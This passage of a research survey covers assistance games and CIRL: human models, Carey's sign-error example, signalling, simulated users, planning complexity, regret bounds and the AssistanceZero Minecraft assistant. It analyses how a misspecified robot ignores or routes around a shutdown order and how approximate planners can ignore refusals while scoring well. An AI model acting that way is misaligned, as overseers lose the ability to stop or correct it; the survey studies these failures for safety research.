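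They conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which no amount of observation can supply. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. A machine therefore could not learn what people want just by watching them for long enough, but how much designers would have to add is still open. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, and the paper suggests looking for a minimal set. But this agreement has limits. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other.

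### How a wrong model disables the off switch

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a mistake in the model can affect shutdown. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so that robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. All the robots assume that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise gives a random one.

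Suppose θ is 1 and the robot is faulty. The human orders the safe action, but the robot takes the risky one, so she orders it to shut down. The risky action is better under the faulty reward function whatever θ is, so the robot can only interpret her order as one of her rare slips, and it carries on. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the human's expected result. The other cases contribute at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so she would do better never to turn the robot on. The off-switch theorem does not apply here because it requires the robot's beliefs about her preferences to be right.

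If the designers hard-code shutdown, the human can order the safe action first and then tell the robot to shut down if it disobeys. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a route avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it, and her expected result is negative again.

Testing could miss even a mistake as crude as a sign error. In this game, the faulty robot and the sound one behave identically whenever θ is 0, so half of all tests would not reveal the error. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same problem and a wrong discount rate can cause related ones.

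### When the human knows the robot is watching

In the human model used so far, the person ignores the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this assumption alone can leave a person with no way to correct a robot, even when the robot's list of possible goals includes the right one.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and the person moves next. She wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one to the side, or a squat shape, which needs both remaining blocks to the side. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

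Someone building the squat shape as if she were alone has to put her block at the side. Someone building the L can start with either block, so the robot assumes she does each half the time. If the robot's prior on the squat shape is b and it sees a block go to the side, its posterior is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot can't learn more than this from her move, however rational it thinks she is, because the two actions are equally good for building the L. With b = 0.2, the posterior is one third. The robot builds whichever shape it thinks more likely, so it builds the L whenever b is below one third.

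Now suppose she wants the squat shape and b is 0.2. If she puts her block at the side, the robot still favours the L and puts the last block on top. If she puts hers on top, the robot is certain that she wants the L and puts the last block at the side, so she gets the L either way. The same ceiling appears whenever all the best actions for the person's real goal are also best actions for some other goal.

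The remedy is for the robot to treat her action as a signal. It gets there by reasoning through four levels:

1. A person builds as if she were alone.
2. A robot expects this, and usually but not always makes the best reply.
3. A second person knows how that robot would react, and chooses her block with this in mind.
4. The real robot assumes that it is working with the second person.

With b = 0.2 and β = 1, the imagined robot responds to a block at the side with another block at the side 34% of the time. For a person who wants the squat shape, starting at the side is therefore worth 0.68 on average and starting on top is worth −0.24. For a person who wants the L, the values are 1.32 and 1.76. Each person now strictly prefers one start, although the two starts were equally good for the L when the person was building alone. If its prior gives the squat shape any nonzero probability, the real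 robot takes a block at the side as proof that the person wants that shape, and completes it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one pass through these levels gives the best possible strategy in action-separable games, where every goal has signalling actions that it shares with no other goal and signalling does not make the result worse. The computation grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. Many games fall outside this class, including the office-supplies game, where θ can be any number between 0 and 1 and three opening moves are too few to signal every value.

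The proof also assumes a perfectly rational person. Under the paper's formulas, if b is 0.2 and the real person's β is 1, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the squat shape only to about 31%, so it still builds the L. At β = 3 the belief reaches 53%, and at β = 10 it reaches 95%. The signal also depends on the imagined robot sometimes making mistakes. If the imagined robot's β is 10, the person who wants the squat shape gains only 0.0025 of a point by choosing the side over the top, and a real person might not notice. The paper tests the method on the building example and reports no experiment with human participants.

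### Why reading signals can backfire

A robot that expects signals will misread people who aren't sending any. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that in any game where human and robot share a payoff, a robot that expects signals from a person who sends none does no better than a robot that expects none from a person who does. The building task illustrates this. If 20% of people want the squat shape, the average scores are:

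| | She builds as if alone | She signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she builds as if alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot assumes she signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The robot in the first row always builds the L, which is right for 80% of people and worth 2 to them. The robot in the second row always builds the right shape for people who signal. But when people build as if alone, half of those who want the L start at the side, and the robot builds the squat shape instead. On average, the second robot does better than the first only if more than half of people signal.

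Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what the person does, and so gives her more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This is true in the building task, where the robot in the first row never builds the squat shape for anyone. A higher average score does not mean more control for the person here, just as more obedience did not always mean more benefit when Milli and colleagues compared the two.

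Milli and Dragan also tested the two kinds of robot on data from sixty people who had moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. Some people were only trying to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn the learner's points as well. The robots had to work out which colours were dangerous. With people who were not teaching, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse than the robot that took their moves at face value. With people who were teaching, it still did slightly worse, although that difference was not significant.

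One reason was that people differ. The teaching model better described only 70% of the people told they had a learner, and the rest looked more like people playing for themselves. In simulations, this mixture cut the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90% and left the other robot almost unaffected. The mixture explained only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

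A more accurate model of the teachers did not improve the robot's guesses, and Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts people better can even make the guesses worse. In their example, a person has goal A or goal B, and one action occurs under both. One model matches the frequency of every action exactly, so it predicts the data best. A second model wrongly doubles the frequency of the shared action under goal B. Goal B is twice as common in the data as goal A, but the robot's prior treats them as equally likely. The second model's error makes up for the wrong prior, so the robot guesses better with it. Designers who corrected the human model but not the prior would therefore make the robot's guesses worse. This matters for the middle reading of "solve", which relies on people repairing a system's mistakes as they find them.

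### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers can also judge human models by testing them, as they did with several for the Minecraft assistant. For language models, the simulated user in training serves as the human model, because the assistant learns from it what people mean by what they write. Developers usually create this simulated user by telling a model trained as an assistant to role-play a user.

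Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users. Real users reveal what they want gradually and phrase it poorly, whereas assistants write clear, cooperative messages. To simulate users more realistically, the researchers trained a model on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. In simulated conversations about coding and mathematics, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded 74.6% of the time when an assistant played the user and 57.4% when the new model did. The second figure also comes from a simulation, so it only estimates how GPT-4o would do with real people.

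The closest thing to a direct test on real people is still the study by Suh and colleagues, in which only the simulator fitted to real users produced a better assistant. They also used a benchmark built from real conversations to check whether a more capable simulator would close the gap. Replacing a 14-billion-parameter role-player with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one only from 61% to 63%. Enlarging the simulator fitted to real users from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the rate from 68% to 75%. In this experiment, greater capability improved the model of the human only when that model had learned from human data. The fitted simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and was not significant in mathematics or coding, where the right answer depends less on the user.

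Simulators are weaker at judging whether a user is satisfied. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* compared simulators' ratings of an assistant with reference ratings on 4,000 real conversations. The rank correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reference ratings were themselves guesses that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from the conversations. In the wider data, users criticised the assistant in about 14% of their replies and praised it in about 1%. The other 85% were neutral, so most replies give little direct evidence of what the user thought of the answer.

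Another gap is what users leave out. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained customer-service agents with simulated users who stated every detail, then hid about 40% of the sentences in the users' replies. The success rate of the 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 54% to 41% on one set of tasks and from 86% to 75% on another. Training with incomplete replies from the start did not reliably help. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a gap, but its success rate changed by less than two points. The researchers got better results by making the agent write down what the task needed and what was still missing, and using these notes to decide which of its steps to reward. All the users were simulated, so the study does not measure how often real people leave things out.

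### Whether small errors are fatal

Critics conclude from results like these that a human model can be nearly right and still lead to disaster. An error in a single sign, a discount rate or a guess about whether somebody is signalling can change what the robot believes a person wants, and the robot may be very confident in the result. Testing the model's predictions will not necessarily reveal the error. Since behaviour alone cannot separate wishes from mistakes, the robot has no independent way to check its conclusion.

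Defenders answer that a robot would not depend on one kind of evidence. People reveal what they want in purchases, laws, arguments, novels and complaints, as well as in what they say when asked. An error in interpreting one kind of evidence should conflict with the others. Steinhardt and Evans, who think learning from behaviour is promising overall, cite trillions of data points in Facebook's logs alone, as well as videos, history books and literature.

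How much it helps to combine sources of evidence about what people want depends on whether the sources' errors are independent. Suppose nine sources each have a 70% chance of giving the right answer to a question. If their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. If the robot interprets all nine through one human model that has a 70% chance of being right, and the sources are all right or all wrong with it, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one source. Real evidence lies between these cases, because a novel and a shopping receipt mislead in different ways, but interpreting either requires a theory of how people's wishes affect what they do.

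The data is also less informative than its volume suggests. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet companies mostly hold short snapshots of many people, while learning someone's long-term goals requires following that person for a long time. The long records companies do have cover what people do online, so a log may show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam she was reading them for. With video, someone first has to decide what counts as an action. If a pilot under attack hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about his values.

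The defenders' argument is therefore strongest where Shah made it, for preferences such as the wish to stay alive, which nearly every source supports under any sensible human model. A robot would get those wrong only with a model something like the reversed Alice, which designers can rule out with a very weak assumption, for example that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. The argument is weaker where sensible models disagree, as they do about whether Alice wants to spend her evenings scrolling. In those cases, the robot's uncertainty protects people. The algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting stayed uncertain about the unfinished paper because its designers had given it a second explanation for the delay, one that psychologists had already documented.

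## How hard assistance games are to solve exactly and approximately

Even if designers had a model of people that they could trust, they would still have to work out how the AI should act on it. This is much harder than planning for a fixed objective, because what the AI does now affects what it will know later.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game to show why. A person and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The robot doesn't know which, and she can't tell it. At each step, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both score 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

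Suppose a robot helps a person cook without knowing which recipe she has in mind. If she chooses ingredients by a fixed rule that ignores what the robot might do, the robot can treat her as part of its surroundings. The game is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts over time without seeing part of the situation, here the recipe. The robot has to plan over its beliefs about the recipe as well as the food on the table. If there are three portions on the table, it may need to act differently when it is 70% confident that she wants soup than when it is 40% confident. With two possible recipes, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and each extra recipe adds another dimension.

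The robot's plan must also include a response to everything she might do. If each of them has four options at every step, there are four one-step plans. A two-step plan needs an action now and a reply to each of her four options, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. There are 4²¹ three-step plans, or more than four trillion. Planning algorithms discard most of these plans, but not always enough to make the problem solvable in practice.

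### What complexity theory shows

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the worst-case effort grows with problem size. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial of that size, such as its square or cube. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares planning problems with a limited number of steps, and *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) covers the case without a limit.

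| Planning problem | Complexity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole situation | P-complete | Efficient algorithms exist |
| One agent that sees only part of it | PSPACE-complete | Almost certainly no efficient algorithm for every case |
| Two or more agents that see different parts | NEXP-complete | Provably no efficient algorithm for every case |
| One agent that sees only part of it, with no limit on steps | Undecidable | No algorithm can always tell whether a good enough plan exists |

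Choosing an assistant's best action is hard even when the assistant sees everything a person does and lacks only her goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues showed in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that this problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome.

The discount factor in an assistance game helps when there is no limit on steps. If it is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the steps after the first 66 are together worth less than 0.01. A planner can ignore them and still come within 0.01 of the best plan, but it must still plan 66 steps under uncertainty. According to a table of known results in *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009), no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal plan for every POMDP with limited steps unless P = PSPACE, which few computer scientists believe.

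These results are for the worst cases, and some kinds of assistance are easy. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, consider a person who accepts the assistant's action when it helps and can easily ignore it when it doesn't. In this setting, a simple policy that doesn't plan ahead does almost as well as an assistant that knows the goal. Its loss is at most the entropy of the assistant's initial beliefs about the goal, a measure of how much it has to learn. The entropy is about 10 bits for a thousand equally likely goals and only about 20 for a million. But this kind of assistance raises no control problem, because a person who can ignore every bad action doesn't need to be able to switch the assistant off.

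### The saving from knowing that the human is informed

Planning for two agents is hard because each has to choose without knowing what the other has seen. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this planning is hard using a problem in which each agent sees one square of an enormous grid and must name a tile for it, and the two tiles have to fit together wherever the squares are. An assistance game is easier because the person sees everything the robot sees and also knows the goal. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a single-agent POMDP.

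This agent works like a coordinator. At each step, it gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". With two recipes and four options each for the person and the robot, there are 4² = 16 rules and 64 combinations of a rule and a robot action. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible goals, so with ten recipes there are more than four million combinations.

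Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules by planning backwards from the last step. At each point, their planner has already worked out how the robot would respond later to anything the person does, so it can find the best of her four options for each recipe and drop the others. With ten recipes and a given robot plan, this takes 40 calculations instead of a search through about a million rules. They prove that the result is still optimal. The planner can also replace her best option with probabilities from a model of imperfect choice, such as the Boltzmann model.

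With two ingredients and three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in under a third of a second. Adding ingredients made the games harder to solve than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the older method did not finish in two hours and the new one took five seconds.

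In the optimal solution to one of these games, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing doesn't help make the sandwich, but the robot interprets it as a request for one. The planner computes strategies for both players, but designers control only the robot's. When simulated people followed strategies like these, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if the people made mistakes. When they chose ingredients as if they were cooking alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the people were perfectly rational and about 40% if they were error-prone. A small pilot study found some signs that real people try to teach a robot what they want, though Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

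They also adapted two approximate methods for larger games, including one with about 10¹⁰ states. One method calculates good plans only for a sample of possible beliefs. Its error is at most the range of rewards, multiplied by the largest distance from any possible belief to the nearest sampled one, and divided by (1 − γ)². If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a distance of at most 0.001. If the robot could hold any belief, about 1,000 evenly spaced samples would be enough for two recipes, but three would need almost 900,000. The method often does better than this proven bound.

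Even with the 2018 reduction in computation, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider planning over beliefs too slow for a robot to do while working with a person, except in a special class of games that it can solve in one step.

### A guarantee for a repeated game

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues obtained a much stronger result for a simpler game. A person and an assistant play T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and replies with an action. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

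A policy for the person gives an action for each preference, and a policy for the assistant gives a reply to each of her actions. With 10 preferences and 5 actions each, she has 5¹⁰ policies and the assistant has 5⁵. Together they have 5¹⁵ joint policies, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

Rᵅ = α × (total reward of the best fixed joint policy in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned)

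If α is 1, the pair competes with the best joint policy, and a smaller α sets an easier target. An algorithm succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

The algorithm relies on two simplifications. First, once the assistant's policy is fixed, the person's best policy follows, because whatever her preferences are, she can choose the action with the best result. This leaves only the assistant's policy to choose. Second, that policy amounts to a menu in which each item pairs one of her actions with the assistant's reply, and she picks the item she likes best.

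Menus also have diminishing returns. Adding an item worth 0.8 to Alice raises the value of an empty menu by 0.8, but raises the value of a menu that already has an item worth 0.6 by only 0.2. Functions with this property are called submodular, and computer scientists have good approximate methods for maximising them. Here the constraint is that the menu can contain only one reply to each of Alice's actions.

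The method first solves an easier problem in which the assistant may split its choice among several replies, then picks one reply to each action at random, in proportion to the split. This second step can lose value. Suppose only one reply would satisfy Alice, and the split gives it a one-fifth share under each of her five actions. The shares add up to 1, so she counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem. But if the five random picks are independent, the chance that all of them miss that reply is 0.8⁵, about 33%. As the number of actions grows and the shares shrink to match, this chance approaches 1/e, about 37%. The method therefore guarantees only 1 − 1/e of the value, about 63%.

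Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the person and the assistant can reach this share of the best joint reward by learning separately, in time that grows polynomially with the numbers of preferences, actions and rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve many problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

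The proof uses a coverage problem. Suppose Alice can send k signals whose only effect is to inform the assistant, and each of the assistant's possible actions satisfies some of her possible wishes. The best joint policy assigns an action to each signal so that the k actions together satisfy as many wishes as possible. Computer scientists already knew that guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimum on this problem is NP-hard in general, so guaranteeing it for every assistance game must be at least as hard. This is again a worst case, and a game with only three signals and a hundred actions would be easy to solve by trying every combination.

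### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that the human, Alice, also runs a learning algorithm. She has to follow her half of a computed joint policy, even when it calls for an action that is useful only because of how the assistant responds. Regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so cutting the average regret per round by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

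A faster version needs only 100 times as many, but it relies on a code that Alice and the assistant agree on beforehand, which no real user would use. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, Alice announces a change of policy with a set sequence of 12 actions, then uses 5 more to specify the assistant's new policy.

"Efficient" also means efficient relative to the number of possible preferences, which exceeds a million if Alice's wishes depend on the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. Each round lasts for only one exchange. The researchers leave open what happens in a long interaction with someone whose preference stays the same, where an AI could become fully updated.

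Their most important assumption is that all of Alice's preferences are fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can change what she wants. They prove that learning can fail completely without this assumption. In their example, Alice has one fewer signal than she has preferences, and the assistant must guess which preference she has. With ten preferences and nine signals, some fixed joint policy would, in hindsight, have been right at least 90% of the time. But an opponent who chooses each preference after studying the earlier rounds can limit the pair to 50% on average. The weaker target, 63% of the best score, would be about 57%, so the pair would miss that too.

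Real preferences are not chosen by an opponent, and people may become easier to help as they get used to an assistant. But the assumption also rules out an assistant that makes Alice easier to please by changing what she wants, which is one of the dangers Russell lists. If an assistant did this, a high reward would not be evidence that it had served her original preferences.

### Why a reward guarantee does not guarantee deference

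An assistant can earn most of the available reward without ever deferring, as the hotel booking illustrates. Rob believed the hotel was worth between −40 and 60 to Alice. The theorem requires values from 0 to 1, so we add 40 and divide by 100. Suppose they repeat the decision many times. Each time, Alice signals whether she would like the hotel, and Rob either heeds her or doesn't.

| What Rob does | Average score | Share of the best score |
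|---|---|---|
| Asks, and follows her answer | 0.58 | 100% |
| Never asks, and always books | 0.50 | 86% |
| Never books | 0.40 | 69% |
| Does the opposite of what she says | 0.32 | 55% |

The 63% line is at about 0.37. A robot that never asks Alice anything and one that never books a hotel both score well above it. Only the robot that does the opposite of what she says falls below it.

This example is an illustration and proves nothing about the algorithm. The assistant that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe learns the best reply to each signal separately, so in a game this small it would probably learn to follow Alice's answer. But the 63% guarantee would hold even if it did not.

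The way the booking assistant would learn is also a poor model for shutdown. It observes only the reward for the reply it gave, so to learn what booking is worth after the user has said no, it must at least occasionally book against her wishes. That is tolerable with hotels but not with shutdown. The assistant also does not need a probability distribution over her preferences, since it can work with only a list of its own actions and the rewards it receives. Any deference it learned would come from reward rather than from uncertainty about her preferences, so the off-switch argument would not apply to it.

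The comparison also depends on where the scale starts. On the original scale, always booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18, so Rob gets only 56% of the best score by never asking. If the scale starts at −1,000 to include a disaster, he gets 99%. The worse the possible outcomes, the less a percentage guarantee shows about whether the assistant listens in ordinary cases. The guarantee is also weak protection against the disaster, because an assistant would still meet it if it matched the best policy in 64% of rounds and caused the worst possible outcome, worth 0, in the other 36%.

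### Whether approximate solutions are good enough

Researchers who want to build assistance games can answer the complexity results by pointing out that hardly any field waits for exact solutions. Nobody has solved chess, yet programs beat every human player, and delivery companies plan good routes without finding the shortest ones. *AssistanceZero* applies the same reasoning to assistance games, arguing that methods from game-playing programs can work where exact planning is infeasible. This is a good answer, because the complexity results show only that no efficient algorithm can solve every case.

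It is less convincing as an answer about control. A chess program's mistakes lose games, and its developers can count the losses. A robot's incentive to defer, however, is the difference in value between deferring and acting on its own, and an approximation's error can be larger than that difference. When Rob had serious doubts, asking was worth 8 more than booking, so a planner guaranteed to come within 5 of the best plan would have to ask at least some of the time. When Rob was 90% sure, asking was worth only 0.5 more, so the same planner could book every time and still meet its guarantee. The guarantee therefore no longer ensures that the robot asks once it is confident enough, and a robot with a wrong prior also grows confident.

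This problem is worse when refusals rarely matter. If Alice's refusal matters in only one round out of 1,000, ignoring it lowers the assistant's average score by a thousandth of the loss in that round. An assistant could score almost perfectly on average and still fail every time somebody tried to stop it.

Some approximations also remove the robot's reason to ask about its goal. A common shortcut, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac adapt, is to plan as if the robot will know the goal for certain after the current step. This is harmless in the games they study, where one human action reveals the goal, but they acknowledge that it is usually optimistic. Suppose Rob can cancel the hotel for free tomorrow, and that asking Alice today lowers the payoff by 1. If Rob expects to know her wishes by tomorrow, booking now and cancelling if necessary looks worth 18, and asking looks worth 17, so Rob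 books without asking. Tomorrow it knows no more than it did today, and if it keeps reasoning this way until the deadline for cancelling, the booking is worth only 10 on average.

Approximation can also err towards caution, for example if a planner underestimates how well the robot could do alone. The complexity results give no reason to expect that errors will usually favour ignoring people. Neither Malik and colleagues nor Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove anything about the direction of errors, because all their guarantees are about value.

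A guarantee useful for control would limit how often the assistant acts against a refusal, however good or bad its plans are otherwise. The ranked design of Benavoli and colleagues comes closer to this, because a robot that ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above its task can plan the task badly and still shut down. Designers could then approximate the hard part, learning and serving Alice's preferences, as roughly as their computing power required, as long as the robot computed exactly the comparison that puts the instruction first.

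## A trained assistant with an unknown goal: the Minecraft experiment

Until 2025, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, trained an assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. It never sees the house plan, so it has to infer it from what the player builds and breaks.

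### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. At each step a player can do nothing, move one space, break a block or place one. Because placing a block means choosing a location and a type, there are over 20,000 possible actions, though the rules exclude most of them at any moment, for example by letting players reach only nearby blocks. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps.

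The hidden preferences θ are a house plan that gives the block type for every location. The plans come from a dataset of houses that people built however they liked, and the researchers held out some for testing. The player sees the plan as a transparent overlay on the game. The assistant sees the blocks, where it and the player are standing, and who last changed each location, but the two cannot talk to each other.

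An action earns 1 point if it reduces by one the number of placements and removals the house still needs to match the plan, and loses 1 point if it increases that number by one. The player and the assistant both receive the points, whoever acted. If the assistant thinks a block has a 70% chance of belonging where it puts it, placing the block is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 30% it is worth −0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0, so a cautious assistant builds only where it is more than 50% sure. Some jobs, such as digging out a foundation that the player has already outlined, need little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding the final decorations, need a lot.

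Inferring the goal is easier than the figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals suggests. Houses have floors, roofs and level walls, so one finished corner reveals a good deal about the rest. But there are still too many possible goals for any method to keep a separate probability for each one.

### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that trains the assistant over many games by making actions that led to high reward more likely. They paired the assistant with a simulated player that imitated real ones, then tested the pair in 1,000 games with new houses. Alone, the simulated player completed 70.8% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With the PPO assistant, the player completed 71.6% with 203, and the assistant built 0% of the house.

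PPO had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, using only the shared score. That score is a very noisy signal because it includes the player's moves, which the assistant can influence only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the data is that building loses points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

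Removing the network's memory raised its share to 2.2%, which surprised the researchers. Rewarding the network only for its own moves raised the share to 3.5%, and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type raised it to 7.2%, the best of more than 20 variants. The worst variant scored −14.4%, leaving the house less complete than if the simulated player had worked alone.

### Planning with a predicted house

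The researchers then adapted AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. It looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves. Its neural network has two outputs, called heads. The policy head suggests promising moves, and the value head estimates how good a position is. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it is given the rules, including what counts as winning. But in the building game, the next position also depends on what the player does, and the score depends on a plan hidden from the assistant.

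The new algorithm therefore adds two heads. One predicts the player's next action, and the other gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house. To choose a move, the assistant repeats a short simulation many times:

1. It picks an action that has done well in earlier simulations, or one that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the player from the predicted probabilities.
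3. It works out the resulting position and estimates the score by averaging over the predicted house.
4. It continues until it reaches a position it has not examined before, takes the value head's estimate there, and uses the result to update its estimates for the earlier moves.

The assistant ran 100 simulations per move in training. In testing it ran 20, roughly the number an ordinary graphics card could run in real time. It favoured the action the search tried most often.

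After each simulated move by the player, the network predicts the house again, so the search takes into account what the assistant would learn by waiting. Suppose a wall has a 60% chance of continuing one block further. Placing the block now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the player's next move will show whether the wall continues, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, because the assistant will then build only if it does. The 0.95 is the discount for a one-step delay. This is the value-of-information argument from the hotel example, except that the assistant learns by watching the player and doesn't need the player's permission.

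The network predicts the house using 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 locations, so the number of possible goals is no obstacle. However, it forecasts each location separately. If the walls are either all stone or all wood, it can only predict that each block is equally likely to be either. This does little harm here, because the score adds up block by block, and the network can revise all its forecasts once the player places her first stone block. Many human preferences don't split into parts like this. For example, whether someone would enjoy a holiday depends on how the flight, the company and the weather go together.

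The researchers trained the network by comparing its forecasts with the true plans, which they knew because they had chosen them. Its assistant built 27.0% of the house. The pair completed 79.8%, and the simulated player's actions fell from 200 to 158. About nine of the assistant's 27 percentage points were additional progress, and the other 18 replaced work the player would have done herself.

The comparison with PPO was not completely even, since the new assistant trained for about 8.2 million steps and PPO for about 4.9 million, judging by the published settings. But training PPO to predict the house had not helped it, so the new assistant's advantage probably comes from planning with its predictions. Memory had not helped PPO either, but without it the new assistant's share fell to −0.6%.

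### Eight simulated players

An assistant that helps a simulated player may still be useless to a real one, so the researchers compared eight ways of simulating people. They had recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine alone and nine with an experienced Minecraft player as assistant. Two of the simulated players learned to maximise the score without using this data. Three learned to imitate the recordings, one from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. The last three used piKL, a method that searches for high-scoring moves but stays close to what the imitation model would do.

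The table compares one simulated player of each main kind. Those that learned from recordings used all of them. Prediction error measures how poorly a model predicts what people did when they played alone, so lower is better.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-maximising, PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Score-maximising, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
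| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The PPO player, which approximates the Boltzmann model, built about three times as much as real people did in the first three minutes. If its prediction error is in natural logarithms, the usual unit in machine learning, it also predicted people's actions worse than a model that spread its guesses evenly over 20,000 actions, which would score about 9.9.

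The imitation player predicted individual moves best but built too slowly. Small mistakes led it into situations the recordings didn't cover, where it made more mistakes. piKL has a setting that controls how far the search can depart from imitation, and the researchers chose a value that made the piKL player about as fast as real people.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated players and tested it with all eight. The piKL players produced the best assistants and the two score-maximising players the worst. Pure imitation predicted people slightly better than piKL but produced worse assistants, which fits Milli and Dragan's finding that a model that predicts people better does not always help a robot infer their goals better. However, this comparison used simulated players, and the researchers tested only the piKL-trained assistant with real people. The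 experiment therefore doesn't show how much the choice of human model matters when an assistant works with real people.

The piKL player also chooses its moves as if the assistant will do nothing. It resembles the person in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example who builds as if she were alone, except for what its imitation model learned from sessions with a helper. The assistant therefore had little practice with players who deliberately signal what they want.

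### The comparison with other training methods

The researchers also built assistants in ways that resemble how companies train language models. For pretraining, they had the imitation player build 10,000 houses, removed the plans from the records and trained a network to predict the player's next move. This assistant works like autocomplete and acts when it is confident of what the player will do next. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the network further to copy the experienced Minecraft player who had helped in half the recorded sessions, and chose the best of 540 combinations of settings.

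| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

These results come from the piKL player, which finishes more of the house alone than the imitation player in the earlier tests. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, far fewer examples than companies give a language model. But the assistance-game method produced a much better assistant from the same recordings, because a simulated player can practise with an assistant for millions of steps.

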